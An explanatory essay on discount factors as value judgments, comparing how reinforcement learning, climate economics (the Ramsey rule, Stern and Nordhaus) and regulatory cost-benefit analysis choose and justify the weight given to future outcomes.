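# Discount Factors as Value Judgments in AI, Climate Economics and Regulation

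## What a discount factor does and where a value judgment enters

A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1, usually written γ (gamma), that determines how much less a later outcome counts than an earlier one. Each time step of delay multiplies the outcome's weight by γ, so a reward k steps away counts γᵏ times as much as the same reward now. Engineers set discount factors when they train AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Economists express the same idea as a yearly percentage, the discount rate, when they weigh the damage from climate change against the cost of preventing it. Government agencies do the same when they decide whether a regulation is worth its cost.

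In reinforcement learning, the usual default is γ = 0.99. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*, part of a public library of training algorithms, uses that value unless the user sets another, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) calls it "the default discount factor". The number has no unit of time, so the annual discount rate it implies depends on the length of a step. If one step is a year, 0.99 amounts to a discount rate of about 1% a year, which would be a low rate in climate economics. If one step is a day, discounting over 365 steps leaves a benefit one year away with about 2.6% of its weight, which amounts to a discount rate of roughly 3,800% a year.

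### Returns, horizons and present values

An agent in reinforcement learning acts once per time step and then receives a reward, which is just a number. Training aims at the behaviour with the highest expected discounted return. De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, write the return from step t onward as

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

and so on up to the last step T, or for ever if the task has no end. Economists would recognise the sum as the present discounted value of a stream of payoffs, as Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out. For a single payment F due in t years at discount rate r, the present value is F/(1 + r)ᵗ. With yearly steps, γ = 1/(1 + r). With n steps to the year, the equivalent yearly rate is r = γ⁻ⁿ − 1. (Economists also use "discount factor" for the whole accumulated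 weight at a given date, where engineers mean the multiplier for one step.)

The effective horizon is a rule of thumb for how far ahead outcomes still matter. It is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps at γ = 0.99. The formula is the sum of the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, so at γ = 0.99 an endless stream of one unit per step is worth as much as 100 undiscounted units. A reward 100 steps away still has about 37% of its full weight, so the horizon is not a sharp cutoff.

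| Length of one step, at γ = 0.99 | Effective horizon | Weight left after one year | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 100 years | 99% | 1% |
| Month | about 8 years | 89% | 13% |
| Week | about 2 years | 59% | 69% |
| Day | 100 days | 2.6% | about 3,800% |
| Hour | about 4 days | practically none | astronomically high |

Engineers who control physical machinery choose how often the controller acts, so they see directly that γ has no fixed unit of time. In *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (2022), a pendulum task runs with steps of 50, 10 and 2 milliseconds, and γ rises from 0.99 to 0.998 to 0.9996 to keep the effective horizon at five seconds. De Asis and Sutton point out that a discount factor of 0.5 looks very impatient, but if it applies per second and the robot samples every 30 milliseconds, it is about 0.98 per step. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement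 Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (Holme, Rabault and colleagues, 2026) first fixes a horizon in physical time, Tₕ, then computes γ = 1 − Δt/Tₕ from the step length Δt. In the paper's main set-up, this trained better than using one fixed γ for all step lengths. So these engineers care about the horizon in seconds, and they choose γ to produce it.

Over long periods small differences in the rate compound into very large ones. Here is what $1 million due in 100 years is worth today:

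| Discount rate | Yearly γ | Effective horizon | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 0.986 | 72 years | about $249,000 |
| 2% | 0.980 | 51 years | about $138,000 |
| 3% | 0.971 | 34 years | about $52,000 |
| 7% | 0.935 | 15 years | about $1,150 |

An analyst using 1.4% would pay over 200 times as much to avert the same loss as an analyst using 7%.

Another way of weighting time is a hard cutoff, which counts every outcome in full up to a set date and gives everything later a weight of zero. A cutoff at 100 steps and a γ of 0.99 give the same total value to a steady stream of rewards, but a disaster at step 101 keeps about 36% of its weight under the discount factor and has none under the cutoff, however large it is. The last step T in the formula for the return works as a cutoff when the engineer ends an episode (one training run) at a fixed length. Many systems combine a cutoff with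 a discount factor.

### When the number changes the decision

A discount factor matters only if a different value would have changed the choice. In an example from Rawat's survey, a bus engine is either fresh or worn. Running a fresh engine earns 1 per period, with a one-half probability of wearing it out each time. Running a worn engine earns 0.2 per period indefinitely. Replacing it costs 0.5 and supplies a fresh engine for the next period. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the manager does best to replace every worn engine. With everything else unchanged and γ below about 0.61, the manager does best to keep running the worn engine indefinitely.

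Making an agent more patient can also change its choice and then change it back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where one branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The branch's discounted return is 50γ − 50γ², which peaks at 12.5 when γ is 0.5 and falls towards zero as γ approaches 0 or 1. The agent takes this branch only at intermediate values of γ, and takes the other if it is very short-sighted or very far-sighted.

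Neither example involves much of a value judgment, since the bus manager presumably bears both the cost and the benefit. Choosing γ for medical treatment is harder. *Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that adjusts medication and lifestyle advice for a patient with type 2 diabetes. The right γ depends on what the patient wants. They may prefer aggressive short-term control of blood sugar before an important event and a more conservative approach at other times. An engineer who leaves γ at its default makes that choice for the patient, probably without noticing.

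### The Ramsey rule

Economists who want to derive a discount rate, and not merely pick one, usually start from the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + ηg

The growth rate of average consumption per person is g. Eta (η) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At η = 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for a person who is twice as rich, and at η = 2 it does a quarter as much. Delta (δ) is the rate of pure time preference, the rate at which welfare itself loses weight merely because it comes later.

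The rule comes from comparing a dollar of consumption taken from someone today with a sum given to someone living t years from now. If consumption grows at rate g, the later person is richer, and each extra dollar does only e^(−ηgt) times as much good as a dollar today. An analyst who also discounts welfare at rate δ multiplies that by e^(−δt). The sum must therefore grow at δ + ηg a year to make up for the dollar taken, and a project that returns less reduces welfare by the analyst's own standard.

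*Discounting for climate change*, by the philosopher Greaves, lists the values that different economists have used in the rule. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change took δ = 0.1%, g = 1.3% and η = 1, which gives 1.4%. William Nordhaus, the best-known critic of Stern's rate, took δ = 1%, g = 2% and η = 2 in 2008, which gives 5%. Only 0.9 of the 3.6 points between them comes from δ, although public argument has focused on it. The rest comes from growth and η. France's Lebègue report of 2005 set δ to zero and still arrived at 4%, so giving future welfare the same weight as present welfare does not commit anyone to a low discount rate on money.

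### Four reasons to discount

Behind any discount rate there may be four quite different reasons, and they are not equally open to evidence.

The ηg term in the Ramsey rule reflects the possibility that later people will be richer. The growth rate g is a forecast that events can prove wrong, while η can combine a factual claim with a view about justice. The philosopher Parfit (1981), in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, separates the two. The factual claim, which is hard to measure, is that a given sum adds less to the welfare of someone who is better off. The view about justice is that an equal gain in welfare matters less morally when it goes to someone better off. Parfit accepts both as good arguments but denies that either is a reason to discount for time. Wealth justifies the lower weight, and some of our successors may be poorer than we are. The Ramsey rule allows for this, since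 a negative g lowers r and can push it below zero, but a fixed percentage that an agency adopted in better times does not.

One reason to discount a later outcome is that it may never arrive. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) show that γ can stand for the probability that an episode continues for another step, so a γ of 0.99 means a 1% chance of ending at each step. Read this way, the discount factor is a factual claim that can be checked against how often the real task ends. Parfit objects that uncertainty seldom grows at a steady rate each year, and that some predictions become *more* likely to be true the further ahead they reach. It is cleaner to include the probabilities separately, but discounting for risk as well would then count it twice.

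Another reason to discount is that money can earn a return in the meantime. A dollar that a government invests today may be worth several in thirty years, so a project has to do better than that investment. The rate of return is again a matter of fact, but the argument applies only to things that someone can reinvest. Parfit gives the example of an airport that would destroy a stretch of beautiful countryside. Nobody can reinvest next year's enjoyment of the view. He also considers a policy that risks causing genetic deformities. If the government will compensate the victims, a deformity in twenty years is cheaper to provide for than one next year, because a smaller sum set aside now will cover it. If no one will pay the compensation, this reason no longer applies, but using a discount rate makes that easy to overlook. So although the reason looks factual, it often depends on an unstated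 promise to compensate the people harmed.

Finally, someone may hold that welfare matters less simply because it comes later. The parameter δ represents this judgment, which is entirely ethical. Surveys and interest rates can show how impatient people are, but no measurement can establish that a headache in the next century is less bad than a headache now. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, reports that moral philosophers broadly agree that δ should be zero, but suspects that they agree because they overlook some relevant reasons.

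In practice, any of the four reasons, or a combination of them, can produce the same discount rate. A rate of 3% might reflect 2% growth with η = 1 plus 1% pure time preference, a roughly 3% chance each year that all later benefits are lost, or the return on a safe investment. Someone who objects to the 3% needs to know which of these it reflects, because evidence against one has no bearing on the others.

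### Time consistency

Both fields mostly discount exponentially, by the same proportion for each equal delay. One argument for this, regardless of the size of the rate, is time consistency. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) defines a time-consistent policy as one that is best at the start and remains best at every later decision point. Many ways of weighting time fail this test.

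The best-known form of time-inconsistent discounting is hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome at delay t has the weight 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. Experiments find roughly this pattern in humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons. Fedus and colleagues illustrate it with a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people take the $1 million, but many of the same people would wait the extra day if the choice were between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366.

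Suppose k = 1 and t counts days. Tomorrow's $1.1 million is then weighted by half, which makes it worth $550,000, less than $1 million today. When the first payment is a year away, the weights are 1/366 and 1/367, which are so close that the person prefers the larger sum and plans to wait. As the date approaches, the extra day reduces the larger sum's relative weight more. Nine days before the first payment, the two offers are equally attractive. After that, the person prefers the $1 million and abandons the plan, despite having learned nothing new.

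This cannot happen under exponential discounting, because the weight of day t + 1 divided by the weight of day t is γᵗ⁺¹/γᵗ = γ for every t. The person waits if 1.1 × γ is greater than 1, which means γ is above about 0.91, and makes the same choice a year ahead, a week ahead and on the day. Fedus and colleagues cite the economist Robert Strotz's 1955 proof that exponential discounting is the only time-consistent rule among those that measure delay from the present. A rolling cutoff is time-inconsistent, because an agency that always looks exactly ten years ahead ignores a benefit this year if it is eleven years away, then counts it in full next year.

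Hyperbolic weights need not be a mistake. They also arise when a person is unsure how risky the world is and discounts a reward by the chance of surviving to collect it. That person would stick to the plan, because surviving 365 days is evidence that the risk is low. And exponential discounting does not prevent regret. Greaves describes Ben, who gives a doughnut 60% less weight with each day of delay but counts past and present pleasures equally. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday. By Wednesday he wishes he had chosen the two, and he could have foreseen this on Monday. Time consistency ensures that a person keeps to a plan, but the plan can still be very short-sighted, because a γ of 0.5 is as consistent as a γ of 0.999.

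### Three fields that use the number

In reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies the rewards, the step length and the discount factor γ, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to raise its discounted return. Rawat observes that economists treat the discount factor as part of a person's preferences, whereas in reinforcement learning the user often picks it as a tuning parameter, largely because discounting keeps endless sums finite and makes learning more stable.

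Integrated assessment models combine models of the economy and the climate to estimate how emissions warm the planet, how warming reduces later consumption and what it would cost to emit less. Economists use them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the present value of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Most of that damage lies decades or centuries ahead, so the estimate depends heavily on the discount rate. Stern and Nordhaus disagree over how much mitigation pays for itself, and Greaves attributes this disagreement almost entirely to their different discount rates.

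Regulatory cost-benefit analysis expresses the effects of a proposed rule in money, and the rule passes if the present value of its benefits exceeds that of its costs. A rule that costs $100,000 now and prevents $1 million of damage in 100 years passes at discount rates of 1.4% and 2% but fails at 3% and 7%. Official rates have varied by about that much. The editors who printed Parfit's essay remarked that conservationists might argue for a high rate to stop a dam and a low one to save nonrenewable resources, so the choice of rate can be somewhat opportunistic. The justification for discounting is also unsettled. *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis* describes an odd exchange in which theoretically inclined economists increasingly justify the rate with a philosophical claim, that government must respect citizens' own time preferences, while philosophers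 who see little force in that claim accept discounting on the economic ground of opportunity cost.

A γ of 0.99 may well affect a patient's interests when it is used in an agent that manages diabetes, though it affects no one's when the task is a pendulum that swings for five seconds. A 3% discount rate in a rule about damage a century away may well affect people's interests too. Often no one has written down a reason for choosing these values, which raises the questions, in all three fields, of when a default becomes a value judgment and who should answer for it.

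## The view that discounting is a technical device

Many engineers would say that a discount factor expresses no view about the future. They set γ below 1 because it makes the mathematics easier to work with and helps the agent learn faster, and they change it if another value works better. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) compares how biology, economics and machine learning treat delay, and observes that reinforcement learning treats the discount factor mostly as a setting "chosen for computational convenience". If that is all it is, it makes little sense to ask whether 0.99 is fair to a patient's later self. The engineers have good reasons for their view, including some theorems.

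### Finite sums and guaranteed convergence

In tasks that never end, any discount factor γ below 1 keeps the total reward finite, provided that the individual rewards have a ceiling. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's stock and controlling the temperature of a data centre. Without discounting, a controller that earns 1 per step and one that earns 2 per step both collect an infinite total, so comparing the totals does not identify the second as better. At γ = 0.99 the totals are 100 and 200. Tasks that end do not need discounting for this reason, because a finite number of such rewards has a finite sum.

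Discounting also guarantees that a standard method of solving these problems works. The method starts with a guess at the value function V, which gives the discounted return that an agent can expect from each state, and improves the guess by looking one step ahead. This improvement is the Bellman update:

(TV)(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and E V(s′) is the expected value of the state that follows. Suppose two people start with different guesses, V and U, and both apply the update. For any given action the immediate rewards are the same and cancel out, so the new guesses can differ only in the term with γ. An average of differences is never larger than the largest difference, and taking the best action cannot widen the gap. So

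max |TV − TU| ≤ γ max |V − U|

where each maximum runs over all states. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction. It follows that exactly one value function solves the problem, that repeated updates approach it from any starting guess, and that after k updates the error is at most γᵏ times what it was at the start. Rawat credits the general proof to the statistician David Blackwell in 1965.

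In the bus-engine example, with γ = 0.9, a fresh engine is worth about 5.34. If the manager starts by guessing zero for both states, 44 updates guarantee an error of no more than about 0.05, roughly a hundredth of the initial error. The same hundredfold reduction takes up to 459 updates at γ = 0.99 and about 4,600 at 0.999. At γ = 1 the inequality shows only that the gap does not grow, so it no longer guarantees that any number of updates will reduce the error.

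This is a good argument for choosing some γ below 1, but not for any particular value, since it applies to both 0.5 and 0.9999. It also helps explain why engineers discount exponentially. Under hyperbolic discounting, the multiplier from one step to the next rises towards 1. With k = 1, it is 1/2 at the first step and 10/11 at the tenth, as Moghimi and colleagues point out, so no single number below 1 makes the update a contraction. The guarantee holds when the program stores a separate value for each state, but Rawat notes that reinforcement learning has no such general guarantee when a neural network estimates the values, as in most modern agents.

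### Learning from noisy and limited data

In practice, researchers keep γ below 1 mostly because of noise. If each reward has independent random noise of the same size, the variance of the return is 1/(1 − γ²) times the variance of one reward. That is about 50 times at γ = 0.99 and about 500 times at γ = 0.999, so estimating the return equally precisely takes roughly ten times as many trials at γ = 0.999.

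Experiments support this view. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* describes an agent that adjusts a search algorithm's settings while it runs. Higher discount factors helped with the long horizon but made learning less stable, and 0.99 gave the fastest and steadiest learning. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, reports that agents with neural networks generally learn much more stably with a discount factor γ below 1 than with γ = 1, even when the objective involves no discounting. The thesis adds that this makes it less clear whether γ belongs to the task or to the method.

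A lower γ can also help when data are scarce. An agent that plans far ahead relies on a long chain of predictions. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-step prediction is right at every step only about 13% of the time. Discounting gives less weight to the later steps, which the agent can predict least reliably. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows that, for several learning methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a regularisation term, a penalty that discourages an algorithm from fitting noise. In the paper's experiments, how much this helped depended on the size and distribution of the data and on how quickly the influence of the starting state faded.

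Jiang and colleagues had already put bounds on this trade-off in 2015. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, derive a bound that is tighter when the agent's model of its environment is reasonably good. They split the loss from a low γ into two parts:

- **Bias** is what the agent loses by planning over too short a horizon, even if it understands its environment perfectly.
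- **Variance** is what it loses by planning with an imperfect model, and this shrinks as data accumulate.

With little data, a lower γ may reduce variance more than it increases bias. If the agent's actions barely affect what happens next, the bias is close to zero and even γ = 0 does little harm. This may be true of a recommender system whose suggestions today do not change how people respond tomorrow. Lefebvre and Durand also find support for shorter horizons when the agent sees only part of its situation, as in most practical problems.

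*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this most clearly with a foraging task. The agent had up to 5,000 steps to collect 40 items scattered over a grid and was scored on how many it collected. The researchers tried ten discount factors (γ) from 0.5 to 1. With γ = 1, the training objective matches the score exactly, but the best agents had effective horizons of only 16 to 32 steps. In another task, with a large prize that disappeared after 2,116 steps, the best horizon was 128 steps. Someone can therefore train a foraging agent with γ = 0.938 without believing that an item 500 steps away matters less than a nearby one.

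The same evidence counts against leaving γ at a library's default of 0.99, because the best value evidently depends on the task and the data. The technical case for discounting therefore supports tuning γ rather than borrowing a default. Lefebvre and Durand observe that early practitioners working in simulated environments tend to borrow large discount factors from research on Atari video games, while people who build real-world systems with little data often consider only the next reward.

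### The chance of surviving each step

The reading of γ as a chance of surviving each step is also a technical one, and Fedus and colleagues set out why it is exact. Imagine two agents that follow the same policy. One cannot die, and it discounts rewards by γ. The other counts every reward in full but has a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step. The second agent is still alive at step t with probability γᵗ, so a reward R at that step adds γᵗR to its expected total, exactly as much as it adds to the first agent's discounted return. In symbols, the chance of surviving to t is

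s(t) = e^(−λt) = γᵗ, with λ = −ln γ

where λ is the hazard rate. The equality holds for every policy, every starting state and every first action, so the two agents rank all policies identically.

Fedus and colleagues conclude that discounting during training can prepare an agent for dangers absent from training. They tested this in Pathworld, a simple environment where the agent chooses a path, and path i gives a reward of i after i² steps. Nothing could kill the agent during training, but after training each episode had its own unknown death rate. An agent that discounted hyperbolically, which is the right response to that particular uncertainty, estimated the paths' values with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 to 2.809 for fixed discount factors. An agent with a fixed γ of 0.975 still chose the best path.

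Their Atari results support the engineers' view more directly. An agent that discounted hyperbolically improved on a strong standard agent in 14 of 19 games. But as far as the researchers could tell, an agent that learned values over many horizons and then acted on a single ordinary γ did just as well. So the improvement came from learning over many horizons, and using hyperbolic discounting to choose actions made no clear difference.

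The default discount factor is often implausible as a survival probability. With daily steps, a γ of 0.99 implies a 97% chance of not surviving the year. Tannira and Bettencourt report a similar gap in humans and animals, whose discount rates in experiments are 10 to 100 times higher than mortality alone predicts.

Treating the discount factor as the agent's chance of surviving each step also assumes that nothing after the agent's death matters. This is true in a video game, but not in medicine. A hospital may switch off a treatment program after three months, but the patient's kidneys have to last much longer. An engineer who sets γ from the program's expected lifetime weights the patient's health at any later time only by the probability that the program will still be running then.

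### One point now or ten points later

Suppose an agent must choose between 1 point now and 10 points in 300 steps, and both are certain.

| γ | Value now of 10 points in 300 steps | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 1 point now |
| 0.991 | 0.66 | 1 point now |
| 0.995 | 2.2 | 10 points later |
| 0.999 | 7.4 | 10 points later |
| 1 | 10 | 10 points later |

The choice changes at a γ of about 0.9924. If the points are only a score in a game, an engineer can try both values and keep the one whose agent finishes with more points.

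Now suppose that a step is a day, that the 1 point is a day without a drug's side effects, and that the 10 points are the patient's health ten months later. At γ = 0.99 the agent always advises skipping the drug. More data would not help, because the agent already predicts the ten points correctly. The other technical reasons for discounting do not apply either, since the sums are finite and there is no noise. An agent with γ = 0.999 gives the opposite advice from the same facts. Deciding which agent is wrong requires a value judgment about how much the patient's later health should count.

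Some patients would agree with the first agent, perhaps because they doubt they will live long enough to benefit. But smoother training at 0.99 is not evidence that a given patient would agree.

### What rational preferences imply about γ

One might hope to settle the matter by showing that any rational person discounts at a fixed rate, so that only the size of γ is left to choose. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, investigates what follows from seven axioms about rational preference. The first four are close to the standard axioms of expected utility theory:

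1. **Asymmetry:** nobody prefers A to B and also B to A.
2. **Negative transitivity:** if A is no better than B, and B is no better than C, then A is no better than C.
3. **Independence:** mixing the same third option into both A and B, with the same probability, does not reverse a preference between them.
4. **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is worse than B and some other gamble between them is better.

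The other three concern plans that unfold over time:

5. **Irrelevance of unrealisable actions:** two plans that lead to the same course of events are equally good.
6. **Dynamic consistency:** the agent ranks plans the same way just before and just after it takes an action.
7. **Horizon continuity:** if two plans agree for long enough, the difference between them becomes negligible.

Together they imply that the utility of taking action a in state s and then following a plan Π is

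U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)]

This looks like the Bellman equation, except that the multiplier Γ can depend on the state and the action. As long as the agent discounts in the long run, Γ can even exceed 1 at some steps, giving the future more weight than the present. A fixed γ below 1 satisfies all seven axioms but does not follow from them.

Economists had obtained narrower results from stronger assumptions, Koopmans in 1960 and later Meyer and Epstein.

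| Assumptions | Discounting that follows |
|---|---|
| Koopmans: only relative delays matter, and sooner is better | One fixed γ between 0 and 1 |
| Meyer and Epstein: every conceivable sequence of events has a bounded utility | A varying multiplier that never exceeds 1 |
| Pitis: the seven axioms | A varying multiplier that may exceed 1 for a time |
| The four expected-utility axioms alone | No particular form, only a utility for each whole history |

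Pitis rejects Meyer and Epstein's assumption because it requires preferences about impossible events. For example, a chess program does not need to evaluate a game in which White plays the same pawn move forever. Some economists have also moved away from a fixed factor. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes recent economic models in which the discount factor depends on the state and has to be below 1 only on average in the long run.

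A fixed γ fails because it ties the value of a brief experience to the value of a permanent one. Pitis shows this with an agent that walks forever along one of three paths on a cliff and can jump down but not climb back. The preferences he assigns look reasonable, but a model with three states and any fixed γ below 1 ranks two of the paths in the wrong order.

The same thing could happen with hearing loss. Suppose a cure is worth 100, one more day without a hearing aid followed by the cure is worth 99, and one day with a new hearing aid followed by the cure is worth 98.5, because new aids take some getting used to. At γ = 0.99, the day without the aid must then have a reward of 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0, and the day with it a reward of −0.5. Life without the aid is then worth 0 and life with it −50, although the patient may much prefer life with it. An engineer who notices the problem can fix it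 by adding a state for a patient who has got used to the aid.

Pitis also proves that for any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, some set of rewards makes the right policy optimal. This supports the engineers. In the 300-day example, an engineer could keep γ at 0.99 and add a reward of 0.1 for each day of waiting. This exactly offsets the discounting, so the later option is worth 10 from the start. So γ is not a value judgment by itself, because its effect depends on the rewards. But to calculate the right rewards, the engineer must already know how good each of the patient's options is. The theorem also covers only the best policy. Worse policies can still be ranked in the wrong order, which matters because real agents seldom find the best one.

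Pitis concludes that it has "never been established" that fixed discounting suits general-purpose use, for instance as a model of human preferences. Few people had studied the question; *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) names his paper as the only earlier work that extends utility theory to sequential decisions in general. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) finds that the four standard axioms are not enough to justify even rewards that depend only on the agent's latest experience, so it adds another.

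### Doing without a discount factor

Naik and colleagues think engineers should stop discounting in tasks that never end. Under discounting, a policy normally counts as optimal if no other policy does better in any state. A program with a separate entry for each state can always represent such a policy, but a neural network usually cannot. Among the policies the network can represent, one typically does better than another in some states and worse in others, so "the best policy the network can represent" has no clear meaning without a single score to rank them.

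The natural fix is to weight each state by how often the agent visits it. This gives a single score, equal to the average reward per step divided by 1 − γ. The same policy therefore maximises the score for every γ, and the discount factor becomes only a tuning parameter, as the engineers say. However, ordinary algorithms such as Q-learning choose the action with the highest discounted value in each state rather than maximising that score. In Naik and colleagues' example, an agent can have a reward of 1 immediately or a reward of 2 five steps later, and it switches from the first to the second as γ rises. For algorithms of this kind, they write, the discount factor "actually changes the problem being solved".

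They recommend maximising the average reward per step directly, which removes the need to choose a γ. If the choice between 1 point and 10 points came up every 300 steps, always taking the 1 would earn 0.0033 points per step and always waiting for the 10 would earn 0.033, so the agent would wait.

A related criterion is Blackwell optimality, which a policy meets if it remains the best for every γ from some critical value up to 1. The critical value is about 0.61 for the bus engine and about 0.9924 for the patient's 300-step choice. The default of 0.99 lies between the two, so it produces the Blackwell-optimal policy for the bus engine but not for the patient. The critical value depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which engineers seldom know in advance. If they raise γ far enough to be sure it exceeds the critical value, they bring back the instability they were trying to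 avoid.

A stranger defect of average reward is that changing the rewards at any finite number of steps leaves an infinite average unchanged, as Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. If the choice between 1 point and 10 came up only once, the average would be the same either way. Ten years of avoidable illness at the start of an endless task would not lower the average. Blackwell optimality avoids this, since a finite gain still counts at every γ below 1.

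Hutter came to the problem through AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that can learn to act in any computable environment. He wanted a theory without adjustable parameters, but he concedes that the choice of horizon is the "only significant arbitrariness" left. Geometric discounting does not remove this choice, because γ introduces an arbitrary time scale of 1/(1 − γ).

An infinite horizon without discounting can be worse. Hutter imagines an agent that can take l days of holiday after every √l consecutive days of work and is rewarded only on holiday. If it lives for 110 days, it does best to work for 10 and rest for 100. If it lives for ever, it always gains by working a little longer first, so it never takes a holiday and gets no reward. The agent could instead look about as far ahead as it has already lived, which Hutter thinks is roughly what people do. He finds this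 appealing but is uneasy about building in such a limit from the start, and he is unsure whether the choice of horizon will turn out to be a minor detail or a central problem. If even an agent with unlimited computing power needs someone to choose its horizon, the choice cannot be only a way to cope with noisy data and slow computers.

### An aid to learning or part of the objective

The engineers are right that γ is a technical device whenever someone has stated the objective without it. The objective was to collect as many items as possible in the foraging task, and to make the search finish quickly in the work on algorithm configuration. Lefebvre and Durand judge every policy at the Blackwell discount factor, whatever γ produced it. In all three cases a low γ can turn out to be a mistake, because the researchers can compare the agent's results with a standard that doesn't change with γ.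 If a short-sighted agent scores best by that standard, nobody has reason to object to its γ.

When an agent is judged by its discounted return, γ is part of the objective. An agent with γ = 0.99 that skips the drug has done what its objective required, and testing it against its own discounted return will not reveal a problem. Moghimi and colleagues complain that researchers typically treat the discount factor as a fixed parameter or a tuning setting, "with little consideration of its effect on the learned policy". The code looks the same whether γ is a tuning setting or part of the objective, because in both cases a single line sets it to 0.99.

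A hospital could separate the technical choice of a discount factor, γ, from the value judgment by writing down what it wants before training begins, such as the patient's total health over the next twenty years. It could then train agents at 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999 and keep whichever does best by that measure. Choosing a hard cutoff of twenty years is still a value judgment, but it is expressed in years of a patient's life, so a doctor or patient can dispute it without knowing what γ is.

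## The view that future welfare should count equally

Most moral philosophers and many economists think welfare should count equally whenever it occurs, including the welfare of people not yet born. On their view, the rate of pure time preference, δ, should be zero or reflect only the risk that humanity dies out. Similarly, a hospital that aims at a patient's total health over twenty years gives a healthy day in year nineteen the same weight as a healthy day this week.

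The view is much older than climate economics. Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, held that when people live cannot affect the value of their happiness from a universal point of view. He allowed only for uncertainty about how our actions will affect later people and whether those people will exist. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, he applied the view to investment, arguing that a project may be worth funding if future generations' interests count as much as ours, yet be unprofitable at the interest rate at which anyone can borrow. Pigou (1920), in *The Economics of Welfare*, called government the "trustee for unborn generations", with a duty to protect exhaustible natural resources, by law if necessary.

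Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, the paper behind the Ramsey rule, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. He still worked out its effects. Even at a discount rate of about 0.75% a year, an enjoyment today counts roughly twice as much as the same enjoyment in 100 years and four times as much as one in 200 years.

### The argument from impartiality

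The main argument has four steps:

1. From an impartial point of view, the value of a gain in welfare depends on facts such as how large it is, how likely it is and perhaps how deserving the recipient is.
2. A person's place of birth is not one of these facts. A headache in Lima is as bad as an equally painful headache in Oslo.
3. A person's date of birth is not one of them either. If two headaches are otherwise alike, the later one hurts just as much.
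4. So it is as arbitrary to discount welfare for coming later as it would be to discount it for occurring further away.

Parfit accepts that distance and delay tend to correlate with things that matter, but he thinks the correlation is too rough to justify a discount rate. He writes, "A mere difference in timing is in itself morally neutral." If remote places are harder to help, an agency would do better to estimate the cost of helping them than to give every harm 1% less weight for each kilometre from the capital.

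Critics rarely dispute the second step, so the argument depends largely on whether time resembles place. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, reports a supporting argument from the economist Tyler Cowen. In his example, Sarah could live in this century or the next. Her life would go slightly better in the next, and everyone else's welfare would be the same either way. But at a δ of 1%, a century's delay cuts the weight of her welfare to about 37%, so the calculation ranks the earlier life higher even though it is worse for her. Anyone who accepts the Pareto principle, that a change is an improvement if it benefits someone and harms no one, must reject this result.

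Another argument is that discounting has absurd implications for the past. If welfare loses 1% of its weight each year, a death 300 years ago was about 20 times as bad as a death today. An analyst can avoid this by discounting only future welfare, but will then make choices they can foresee regretting, as Ben does with his doughnuts. Greaves thinks this is arguably less serious than making a plan that one knows one will try to reverse, so the case of Sarah is probably the stronger argument.

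### What the view still allows

Someone who counts future welfare equally can consistently discount future commodities, the things people buy and sell. Broome (1994), in *Discounting the Future*, attributes much of the quarrel between economists and philosophers to a misunderstanding on this point. Economists typically discount commodities, while philosophers who object to discounting typically have well-being in mind.

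The Stern Review took almost exactly this approach. Of its 1.4% discount rate, 1.3 points come from the forecast that people will grow richer. At 1.3% growth, people in a century will consume about 3.7 times as much as people today, and with η = 1 an extra dollar will do them about 27% as much good. The remaining 0.1 points represent the chance each year that humanity becomes extinct and nobody is left to benefit, not a judgment that future people's welfare matters less. Over a century, that chance adds up to about 9.5%, which lowers the weight of the dollar from 27% to about 25%.

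If consumption instead fell by 1% a year and nothing else changed, the discount rate r would be −0.9%, and a dollar a century from now would count about two and a half times as much as a dollar now.

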